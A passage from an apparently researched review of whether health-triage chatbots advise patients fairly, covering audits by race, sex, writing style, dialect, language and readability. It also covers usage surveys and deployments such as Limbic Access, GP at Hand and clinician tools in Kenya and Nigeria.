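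An audit's results also depend on how it reveals the patient's identity. DeepSeek's direction ratio was still 1.57 when Young and Matthews changed only the stated gender, but it was 1.02 when they changed only the name, to another typical of the same sex and race. The explicit label therefore probably caused much of the bias, and an audit that used names alone might have missed part of it.

Gemini's results in the same experiment are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender label flipped 19.2% of its answers, while changing gender and name together flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name makes the model's answers more stable. But they ran these extra tests through a different online service from the one that produced the original answers, and all three variations changed between 18.0% and 19.2% of the answers. The switch of service might be a simpler explanation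 for much of that.

In the pain audit's first experiment, one small model seemed to rate almost every group's pain slightly higher than that of white men. The researchers had used two names for white men, and most of the gap came from one of them, "Greg Baker". Ratings for the other, "Todd Walsh", were much like everyone else's. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they could have reported a reaction to one name as a racial difference.

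However, the cue cannot explain all of the disagreement about race. The pain audit used both labels and names, and neither put Black or Hispanic patients at a measurable disadvantage. If anything, the labels shifted results slightly in favour of Black patients. Young and Matthews suspect, but have not tested, that training teaches models to be careful when a text mentions race explicitly.

Differences between generations of models could explain these conflicting results. According to Vohra and Ravikiran's review of earlier work, GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment for different groups, and chatbots from 2023 repeated false beliefs about race and the body. GPT-4 and Gemini later showed no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested newer models than *EQUITRIAGE* did. But Omar and colleagues came closest to repeating the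 same test on a newer model, and they found no improvement with GPT-5. Newer models may instead have been tested on tasks in which bias is harder to find.

The choice of patients supports that suspicion. *EQUITRIAGE* found the largest bias in chest pain, and Gemini's bias was largest among older women. The six cases that Young and Matthews wrote for the pain audit included kidney stones, a broken thigh and a migraine, but no chest pain, and the oldest patient was 45. The name audit had only 12 triage cases. Neither study could have ruled out a bias confined to 70-year-old women with chest pain. Running the *EQUITRIAGE* cases of older women with chest pain on current models would test for that bias more directly than another general audit.

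Finally, the studies changed different details about the patient. Those that found almost no effect varied race and sex, while many of the larger effects concern income, housing, drug use or psychiatric history. Training a model to treat races alike does not necessarily make it treat homeless patients fairly. Race and social circumstances also overlap among real patients, so a bias against homeless patients would do more harm to racial groups with higher rates of homelessness, even if the model never reacted to race.

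### Most tests imitate hospital staff

*EQUITRIAGE* told the model to act as an experienced emergency nurse and gave it a heart rate, a blood pressure and a list of medicines. The pain audit assigned the role of physician, and the children's audit assigned that of an expert in emergency triage. A person at home usually has no measurements to report. A change from ESI level 3 to level 4 also means a longer wait in the emergency department, not a decision to skip hospital.

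Few patients open a message with their race, and many never mention their sex or income. A chatbot may still learn these things from earlier conversations, connected medical records or a passing remark about being between jobs. Audits that state a patient's identity in the first line do not test whether advice changes when the chatbot learns it in these ways.

A few tests come closer to a patient's situation. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* used 45 vignettes and three triage levels: emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. It repeated the test with the patient's race added and found no significant change in triage accuracy, but with 45 cases it could have detected only a large change.

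The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health used a real consumer product, but it was too small to rule out an effect of race, sex or obstacles to care. The evidence therefore does not show whether a consumer chatbot treats groups differently when people ask about their own symptoms. An adequate test would submit the same complaint many times, mention the patient's circumstances the way patients do, and include enough older women with chest pain to detect the bias that *EQUITRIAGE* found.

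## Is the advice as good for people who write differently or in another language?

Chatbots often give worse advice to people who write differently or in another language, although much of the evidence comes from models that are now old. A chatbot can treat people unequally without knowing who they are, because its reply depends on every word of the message. For example, it splits "stomach ache" into a few common tokens, but it splits a misspelling such as "stumick ake" into fragments that were rarer in its training text. This changes the probability of each word in the reply, including "hospital". Hedging, slang, dialect and extra length can also change these probabilities.

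These shifts become a fairness problem because groups differ in how they write. People writing in a second language tend to make more spelling mistakes, and research on authorship has associated hedged and emotional wording with women. But tone can also be medically useful. The emotional phrase "the worst headache of my life", for example, is a red flag. A fair test therefore has to change the style while keeping the facts, and preferably show the reworded messages to doctors too.

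### Typos, hedging and dramatic wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 questions from cancer patients, with most details invented by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They made nine altered versions of each. Some swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others added hedging ("maybe", "sort of"), dramatic or slangy wording, exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the text in all lower or upper case. The typos and extra spaces imitated the writing of people with limited English or little computer experience, and the hedging imitated that of people with health anxiety.

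GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each replied to every version. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home. The table shows how much more often the advice changed than it did when the researchers re-ran the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Changed towards self-care | Changed towards self-care wrongly |
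|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or slangy wording | 12.9 points | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Chatbots wrongly recommended self-care more often when people typed in lower case, as many do on a phone, than when they hedged. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-care suggestions, but that range is how often the advice changed in either direction. The average shift towards self-care was about 4.6 percentage points.

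After most of the changes, the models were more likely to wrongly tell women than men not to see a clinician. Advice about managing at home sometimes changed more often for men, but women more often received wrong advice to stay at home. When the researchers removed all signs of gender and asked the models to guess it, advice still differed between patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men.

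The study is limited because a small language model did some of the rewriting and all of the coding, and clinicians' answers were available for only some of the cases. The dramatic versions were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so length may explain some of their effect. Gourabathina and colleagues say they wanted to show that answers change, and do not claim that any particular rewrite will reliably push advice in one direction.

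### Doctors read the same rewrites

The group's 2026 benchmark, *Sense and Sensitivity*, added the comparison with doctors. Its dramatic wording was milder than before, usually an extra "really" or "very". Ten physicians judged cases in their original and altered forms, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, so the rewrites are less likely to have changed the medical meaning.

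| | Accuracy on original cases | Average change after rewording, where physicians' answer held |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

Qwen matched the physicians on the original cases but lost 13 points on the altered ones, so a high score on tidy text is weak evidence that a model will handle untidy text well. MedGemma's score stayed steady mainly because it started low. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that GPT-4o lost 10.1 points with dramatic wording, but they compared those cases with a different mix of originals, so the smaller figures in the table are fairer.

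The errors in the 2026 benchmark went in a different direction from those in the 2025 study. Its models already tended to recommend unnecessary care, and rewording often made this worse. One reason may be that the 2025 study's measures of harm counted only shifts towards less care. The format also differed, since the earlier models wrote free replies and the later ones had to answer yes or no. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no questions with models similar to those in the first study, and these models also advised self-care much less often than the 36 medical students who judged the same cases. Rewording therefore makes advice less reliable, but whether it causes under-triage or over-triage depends on the model and on how researchers ask the question.

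All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the tone experiment with the chatbots people use in late 2026.

### Patients who lack the medical words

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models, using 60 low-risk health questions, such as the age limits for the HPV vaccine. They wrote each question in English and Chinese, in formal and casual language, and with the vocabulary of someone with high or low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information). Further variations in framing brought the total to 4,320 prompts, which they gave to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3.

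All five models answered every question and seldom used disclaimers to avoid answering. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But when the question showed low health literacy, all five left out more key facts. Across the models, the answers also gave fewer concrete next steps. The average loss was about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one answer in eight or nine scoring a full point lower. The difference is small, but it affects the people least able to notice what is missing.

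Casual language in a question made almost no difference by itself to how much the answer left out. Missing medical vocabulary and loose structure seem to have mattered more. The scoring penalised answers for omissions but not for plain language. Citing a medical authority in the question did not help, and in English it made the answers slightly less complete.

The team also tried instructing the models to keep the medical content the same whatever the user's style, while matching the user's language. This reduced the loss of content by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but DeepSeek's answers contained slightly less than before. These results cover only low-risk questions, so they do not show whether the models would leave out advice to go to hospital.

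Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* reports that models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time in casual, Reddit-style language and 46% of the time in the style of a hospital discharge note. Chatbots may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake in an official-looking document that a patient pastes in than the same mistake in the patient's own words.

### Answers that are hard to read

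Advice can also be unequal in how easy it is to understand. The usual measure is the Flesch reading ease score, which uses the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

On the Flesch reading-ease scale, a higher score means easier text, and plain English scores about 60 to 70. "Go to the hospital now" has five words and seven syllables, so it scores 83. "Immediate evaluation at an emergency facility is recommended" has eight words and 24 syllables, and scores −55. Both give the same advice, but a frightened person with limited English could act on the first much more easily. Readability matters most for safety-netting, where users have to understand a list of warning symptoms and remember it hours later.

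*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) compared the readability of 42,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The study made 84 patient profiles from four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups, and paired each with 500 health questions. Unlike the other studies here, it stated the patient's identity in the prompt.

Answers for intersex patients averaged −3.5 on the Flesch scale, where lower scores mean harder text, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. American Indian and Alaska Native patients received the least readable answers in all five medical categories, with a score of −8.7 for mental health. Answers for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients were almost as hard to read. The largest gaps roughly doubled when the researchers combined sex and ethnicity.

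The answers were hard to read for every group, which is a bigger problem than the difference between groups. Even the men's answers had an estimated reading level of grade 22, beyond a university degree, so hardly any patient would have found them easy. These scores may be so high partly because the formula can count a bulleted list without full stops as one very long sentence. If so, some of the difference between groups could reflect longer lists rather than harder words. The study tested only one small model from 2024, so it gives a reason to check current chatbots for this problem but doesn't show that they have it.

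### Dialect and the search step

An assistant that uses retrieval can disadvantage someone before the language model writes anything, because the vector for a question reflects its dialect as well as its subject. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, using 112,165 replies written by doctors on an online health service. For each patient's question, a search system had to find the doctor's original reply.

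The team compared questions in mainstream English with questions in African American Language, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They tested six systems that rank replies, five vector-based and one that matches keywords. In one experiment, software rewrote 4,999 mainstream questions in the dialect without changing the medical content. All six systems ranked the right reply lower for the rewritten questions. The average loss was equivalent to the right reply slipping from first to second place in 5% to 10% of questions.

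The rewritten questions were sometimes clumsy ("Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitected"), which probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers therefore also compared about 650 real questions that a classifier had identified as African American Language with a similar number in mainstream English. The gap was larger for most of the six systems, though for one the gap could have been due to chance. The two groups also asked about different things, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. Translating the dialect questions into mainstream English before searching did not close it.

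Dialect could affect triage on a platform with a minimum relevance score, such as Microsoft's. If a patient's dialect lowers the score of the right leaflet on headaches, the assistant may answer from a less suitable one. Tang and colleagues measured only the rank of the right reply, so they could not say how often patients would get worse advice.

### The same symptoms in six languages

The clearest evidence on triage across languages is a small experiment with one set of symptoms. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, told Gemini 3.5 Flash about a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea in six languages, 30 times for each experimental condition. The model rated severity almost identically in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. But it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and none of the Hindi or Japanese runs.

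Poor translation does not seem to explain the difference, because translating the Japanese message back into English brought the emergency rate close to that of the original English message. Wong attributes the difference to the model inferring a country from the language. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the emergency rate by up to 76.7 percentage points for messages in other languages. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%.

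Some of this could be reasonable, since countries differ in where people go for urgent care. The Japanese replies would be fair if they recommended an equally quick route, such as a same-day visit to a specialist clinic, but the emergency-room rate alone cannot show whether they did. A Hindi speaker in Chicago, however, would be treated unfairly if the advice suited a different health system. A simple fix would be for developers to have the assistant ask where the user is. Results from one set of symptoms and one model cannot show how common the problem is.

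Larger studies test medical knowledge rather than triage. *HealMed* (2026) gave 14 models exam-style medical questions in nine languages, and average accuracy was lower in all eight translated languages than in English. The commercial models were the most accurate and the most consistent. Qwen3-32B-thinking, the best of the other models, scored 21.7 points lower on average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which included English, Spanish and Chinese. Models have much less digital text to learn from in Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

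More training text can narrow such gaps. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) describes small models trained on medical material in 20 languages. Their scores rose by nearly 40% on average, and in the best case among languages with little text, they more than tripled. Small models start from a low base, though, so the largest chatbots would probably gain less.

Translating good English advice is an alternative, but its quality also depends on the language. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators on hospital discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, they made significantly more errors that could affect a patient's care.

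Many people also mix languages, or write one language in the alphabet of another. *Script Gap* (2025) tested triage on real messages to a maternal health organisation in India, written in Indian scripts and in the Latin alphabet. It estimates that the difference in script could cause nearly 2 million excess triage errors. An assistant that does well on tests in standard written Hindi could therefore make more mistakes when people type Hindi in the Latin alphabet.

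One response is to limit what the language model does. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which the model only picks out the symptoms from a message, using a list in which clinicians matched everyday phrases to medical terms. Rules that clinicians can edit then decide whether the case is an emergency. This makes the decision as consistent and traceable as a fixed protocol, whatever the language. But if the model misses "severe headache" in a message that mixes Hindi and English, the rule for that symptom won't apply.

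### When users reject correct advice

Even an assistant that understands the user perfectly can fail if its advice clashes with what the user expects from a doctor. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) studied this with 200 adults at a large workplace in Bangalore in July 2024. It used three conditions that Indian doctors often treat in ways that guidelines advise against: a common cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache.

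The first 100 participants compared two chat transcripts for each condition. In both, the bot asked similar questions and reached the same diagnosis. One bot then gave guideline-based advice, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other offered antibiotics, an antidiarrhoeal medicine or a painkiller injection, as a local doctor might. Overall, 54% preferred the bot that broke the guidelines, a majority small enough to be due to chance. Preferences differed much more clearly by education. Among participants with a degree, 64% preferred the guideline-based bot, compared with only 28% of those who had left education by grade 12.

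Many participants did not see rest as treatment. One asked why they would "take time from work and go to the doctor" to be told to rest, and another said they would need to see a second doctor "for some real treatment". So correct self-care advice may not keep people out of clinics, and they may also go to a pharmacy for antibiotics they don't need.

For the other 100 participants, the guideline-based advice also included an explanation that mentioned the treatment people expected. For the cold, the bot explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. In this group, 85% preferred the guideline-based bot, and 2% chose the overprescribing bot for all three conditions, compared with 23% in the first group.

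The explanation worked for both education groups, but people with less education still chose the overprescribing bot more often. Some participants disliked the extra text, and one said it was hard to weigh facts "when the body is in pain". In emergencies, the instruction should therefore probably come before the reason. Raghunath and colleagues showed people screenshots about imaginary patients and asked which advice they would accept, so the study does not show what they would do when ill. All the participants worked at or had ties to one urban campus, and rural patients might respond differently.

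### People the tests leave out

Most of these experiments imitate vulnerable users instead of recruiting them. Software added the typos, the hedging and much of the dialect, and researchers wrote the low-literacy questions. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only part of the variation in how patients write. The Bangalore study recruited people with less schooling, and a researcher read the transcripts aloud to anyone uncomfortable reading, which a chatbot on a phone may not do.

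None of the experiments in this section reports separate results for deaf or disabled users. A deaf person whose first language is a sign language may write English with a different grammar, and someone with dyslexia makes different errors from those a program inserts at random. People who dictate because they cannot type depend on speech recognition, which can get a symptom wrong. Older people are also poorly represented. The first group in Bangalore was aged 20 to 58, while many who most need triage are over 70, with several illnesses and a long list of medicines. The Oxford trial and Google's clinic study, which did involve real users, left out people who speak little English.

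## Do these tools widen or narrow gaps in health care?

A triage assistant could give everyone equally good advice and still widen a health disparity (an avoidable difference in health or care between population groups) if the people who already get the best care used it most. An assistant could also narrow a disparity despite giving poorer people slightly worse advice, if they had nobody else to ask. The outcome depends on how many people in each group use the assistant, how much it improves their decisions, and whether they can get the care it recommends.

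### Uptake multiplied by benefit

An assistant's effect on the gap depends on how many people in each group use it and how much it helps those who do. In an invented example, 40% of a better-off group use an assistant, and it leads five more of every 100 users to make a good decision. The group gains 0.40 × 5 = 2.0 good decisions per 100 people. In a worse-off group, the assistant leads eight more of every 100 users to decide well, perhaps because fewer of them have a doctor to call, but only 20% use it. That group gains 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 per 100 people, so the gap widens even though the worse-off users benefit more on average.

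If uptake in the worse-off group were 30%, that group would gain 2.4 and the gap would narrow. At 25%, the gap would stay the same. Both groups are better off than before in all these cases, so a wider gap does not mean that the assistant has harmed the worse-off group.

People who make a good decision can't always act on it. The last two rows of the table assume that 90% of better-off users who decide well can do so, compared with 70% of worse-off users.

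| | Better-off group | Worse-off group, 20% uptake | Worse-off group, 30% uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra good decisions per 100 users | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Extra good decisions per 100 people | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Share of users who can act on them | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Good decisions carried out per 100 people | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

At 30% uptake, obstacles to care are enough to reverse the result, so the worse-off group gains slightly less than the better-off group. The assistant can also do more harm than good, in which case the group that uses it most is harmed most.

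### Who asks chatbots about health

OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. The most detailed figures on who these users are come from the United States. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, the purpose closest to triage.

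| Adults grouped by | Share who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Family income | Lower 28%, middle 33%, upper 48% |
| Education | High school or less 23%, some college 34%, four-year degree 44% |
| Age | 18–29 44%, 30–49 40%, 50–64 32%, 65 and over 17% |
| Race or ethnicity | White 29%, Black 35%, Hispanic 39%, Asian (English speakers only) 56% |

At these rates, a lower-income user would have to benefit 1.7 times as much as an upper-income user to keep the health care gap between the two groups from widening.

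Polls by KFF, a US health policy organisation, suggest a smaller difference. In February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a separate poll of 2,480 adults in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The share was about three in ten across income and education groups. In its summary, KFF still describes such use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education, so the rates probably differ slightly.

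The polls asked different questions. Pew counted everyone who ever uses a chatbot for these purposes, while KFF's May figure covers only those who do so monthly. Better-off people may be more likely to have tried a chatbot for health once or twice, while regular users are spread more evenly across income groups. Occasional users matter for triage too, because a person may need urgent advice only once in several years.

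In Pew's survey, Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to use chatbots for health. In its March poll, KFF found no difference by race or insurance in using AI for physical health, but large differences for mental health. Of uninsured adults, 30% had sought mental health advice from AI, compared with 14% of insured adults. The figures were 21% for Black adults, 19% for Hispanic adults and 12% for white adults. Chatbots could therefore narrow a gap between racial groups while widening one between income groups.

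Low use among older people is a concern because they have the most illness, but someone else may ask on their behalf. Microsoft researchers studied more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January 2026 (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026, *How people use Copilot for Health*). They report that about one in seven questions about symptoms or existing conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent. If a daughter asks about her father's chest pain, a survey would count her as the user, although he benefits. She may not know when the pain started, so it is even more important for the chatbot to ask.

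### Why people turn to a chatbot first

Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2026 that warnings about inaccurate chatbots do not explain why patients use them. Shpiner wrote that the attraction is "not that the tool is wise but that it is available" (quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD*, 2026). Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist at Columbia, makes a similar point in Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'*, which notes that some US specialties have waiting lists of several years.

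Some people use AI for health because they have trouble getting care, but more use it because it is fast. In KFF's March poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health named wanting quick advice as a major reason, while 19% named the cost of seeing a provider and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The last two groups may overlap, so at most 37% of users cited serious difficulty getting care. Most of the others could presumably have seen a doctor but wanted an answer sooner.

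Difficulty getting care was a more common reason for using AI among poorer and younger users. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, cost was a major reason for 32%, and lack of a regular provider was one for about a quarter. Among users under 30, 38% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. epocrates describes a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in which 14% of those who had turned to AI instead of a clinician said they could not afford a visit, and 27% said they did not want to pay for one. NHS GP visits are free, so waiting times and working hours probably matter more to British patients than fees.

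Obstacles to care can lead more poorer people to use chatbots and then prevent them from following the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot because a clinic visit costs too much will face the same bill if the chatbot recommends a visit. A chatbot can help by finding a cheaper clinic, and some people already ask for this. In the Copilot data, about 3% of conversations were about finding or arranging care, and 43% of those involved finding nearby clinics, specialists or other providers.

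Bad experiences with clinicians also lead some people to use chatbots. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. Such experiences could raise chatbot use among people whom clinicians take less seriously, who may also benefit most from a second opinion.

Distrust of doctors is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern. Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust* reports that the share of US adults who trusted physicians and hospitals a lot fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Another analysis found that trust fell 12 points among adults without a college degree between 2019 and 2024. If distrust were the main reason for using chatbots, people with less education should use them more, but in Pew's survey they used them least.

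### When is a chatbot better than nothing?

There is much better evidence on who uses chatbots than on who benefits from them. No study seems to have separately measured how much a chatbot improves triage decisions for richer and poorer users. The Oxford trial found no clear improvement on average, and if the benefit is close to zero for everyone, differences in uptake hardly affect the gap. But there are reasons to expect unequal benefit, since some models give different answers depending on a patient's social circumstances and many do worse in languages with little training text.

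In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) writes that chatbots can offer plain-language explanations and widen access for people with language or literacy barriers. But Menczer argues that when the advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, so independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. Microsoft's researchers had the company's logs but still could not tell whether Copilot users later saw a doctor.

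In a KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a clinician. Among all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for this purpose and 21% had used it without following up, so nearly six in ten young users did not see a clinician afterward. Some of them had minor illnesses and were right to stay at home, while others may have needed care they could not get, but the poll cannot distinguish between these groups.

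Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that critics should compare chatbots with the care people can actually get, which may be none. "It's better than nothing," Adams said. Her argument is strong when applied to people who would otherwise have done nothing, but chatbots can't be limited to those people.

Suppose 100 low-income users have symptoms that need a clinician, and 40 of them would have gone without care. If the chatbot persuades ten of those 40 to seek care but wrongly reassures six of the other 60, who then stay home, four more people get care overall. If it wrongly reassures 12 of the 60, two fewer people get care, even though the same ten still benefit. Under-triage therefore does the most damage among people who would have sought care without the chatbot.

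### A chatbot that refers people for therapy

The most encouraging figures on a real disparity come from Limbic Access, a chatbot that helps people refer themselves for therapy. Several services in NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England, put it on their websites as an alternative to a referral form. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* explains that the chatbot collects contact details and answers to standard symptom questionnaires, then attaches them to the patient's referral record.

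Habicht and colleagues (2024) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that used an online form. Their study covered 129,400 patients in the three months before the launch and the three months after it. The table gives the results as reported in The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*

| | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
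|---|---|---|
| All referrals, before and after | 30,690 → 36,070 | 30,425 → 32,240 |
| Change among Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Change among Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Change among nonbinary people | +179% | −5% |

The Mental Elf reports that referrals to the chatbot services rose 15% overall, but the counts in the table give a rise of 17.5%. By either figure, referrals grew much faster among minority groups. A group that made up 5% of referrals before the launch would make up about 6% after a 40% rise in its own referrals. The larger rise among nonbinary people is probably based on a small number of patients.

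Comments from more than 42,000 patients suggest some reasons. People from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than other patients did, and Black and Asian patients more often mentioned realising that they needed treatment. The comments averaged only 51 characters, so they are weak evidence about motives. In a separate randomised comparison, people rated the chatbot higher than a web form or a similar chatbot without AI, but they were only imagining that they needed a referral.

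Habicht and colleagues did not randomise the services, so something else the adopting services did could explain part of the rise. Waiting times did not get longer compared with the matched services, which is reassuring, but three months is a short time for a queue to build up. Limbic Access is also a commercial product, and some of its developers have co-written research on it.

A referral is only the start of treatment. Wigmore reports that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, called in a commentary on the study for research on whether better access leads to good treatment and outcomes for everyone. The figures also don't measure triage accuracy, since most of these patients had already decided to seek help before reaching the website.

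The chatbot's place in the health service may matter more than how well it converses. It is on the website of the service that will assess the patient, so a completed conversation produces a referral. If a general chatbot recommends therapy, the user still has to find a service, check their eligibility and fill in the form. Connecting a triage assistant to a clinic's booking system could remove some of these steps.

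### The younger, healthier patients of GP at Hand

Babylon GP at Hand, an NHS general practice run through a smartphone app, is a less hopeful precedent. Patients had to leave their existing practice to join. They could then use a symptom checker and talk to a GP by video or phone at any hour, usually within two hours of asking. *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* (Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues, 2020) draws on an independent evaluation that the NHS commissioned and published in 2019.

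Among registered patients, 94% were under 45, 84% were in paid work and two-thirds lived in more affluent areas. People over 70 made up 0.28%, compared with 12% at an average English practice. The registered patients had fewer long-term conditions, apart from asthma, than other people of the same age and sex. The Health Foundation, a British health charity, called them very unrepresentative of the people who use general practice.

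This was partly by design, because Babylon encouraged people who needed frequent face-to-face appointments or found travel difficult to register elsewhere. But similar patterns appeared in services that did not do this. Salisbury and colleagues cite evidence that young adults and white patients at the US provider Kaiser Permanente used electronic tools most, and that use of digital care in Sweden rose with affluence.

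In a survey of the service's patients, 71% said the care was better than at their previous practice, although only about 6% of those invited replied. Nearly half (47%) said they used it more often than their old practice. The extra consultations may have met real needs that a conventional practice could not fit around working hours. But GPs are scarce, and extra consultations with healthy young adults leave less time for sicker patients.

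Although these patients were in good health and had quick access to care, they were higher users of urgent care and the NHS 111 advice line, according to *Lessons from the Babylon Health saga* (Oliver, 2019). Salisbury and colleagues report an apparent fall in their emergency department visits, but the evaluators thought the data were too confounded to support a firm conclusion.

The service could also affect people who never used it. Digital Health's *Funding model for GP at Hand ‘not appropriate’, Ipsos Mori review finds* reports concerns that Babylon avoided the cost of treating patients with complex needs, who stayed with other practices. The example at the start of this section leaves out this effect. If an assistant draws money or staff away from the clinics that poorer patients rely on, those patients lose out even if they use the assistant often.

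A free chatbot is easier to start using than GP at Hand was, and age is less of a barrier. In Pew's survey, people aged 65 and over used chatbots for health at half the overall rate, while the share of patients over 70 at GP at Hand was about a fortieth of that at an average practice. People can also use a chatbot without giving up their doctor. The risk of repeating Babylon's effects is larger when health services replace telephone lines and reception desks with an assistant, because people who cannot use it would lose a route to care they already had.

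### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

In countries with few doctors, researchers have mainly tested language models as assistants for health workers. With this approach, a patient with no smartphone and little schooling can benefit if they reach a clinic that has the tool.

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult reviews clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which partnered with Penda on the study.

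A later randomised trial at 16 of Penda's clinics tested whether the tool improved patients' health. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the trial covered more than 9,600 patients, and the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, ReachMD reports. Antibiotic-related costs were lower with the tool.

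Failure was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. With two equal groups, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be from 2.0% to about 1.2%, and assigning whole clinics rather than individual patients makes detection harder. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks anyway, so better decisions may help only a small minority of them. The tool may still be useful, but the result suggests that fewer errors in clinical notes don't necessarily mean better health.

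*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The team also ran laboratory tests for common conditions, which provide a check that does not depend on anyone's notes.

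Health workers also have to tell good suggestions from bad ones. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that a tool used in African primary care fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters (8.0%). But clinicians adopted its harmful and beneficial suggestions at different rates, and the paper recommends better design and local safeguards before wider use.

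Community health workers often have less training than clinic staff, so they may gain more from these tools but also be misled more easily. Exam questions written for doctors are a poor test of how well a model would serve them. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers as a test set for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

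None of this evidence shows how well patients in these countries triage themselves with a chatbot. The Kenyan patients did not see the tool, and clinicians remained responsible for every decision. The trials compare care with and without a tool, so they do not show whether poorer patients gained more or less than richer ones. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a triage disparity before and after patients got a language-model assistant.

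### The care people get already

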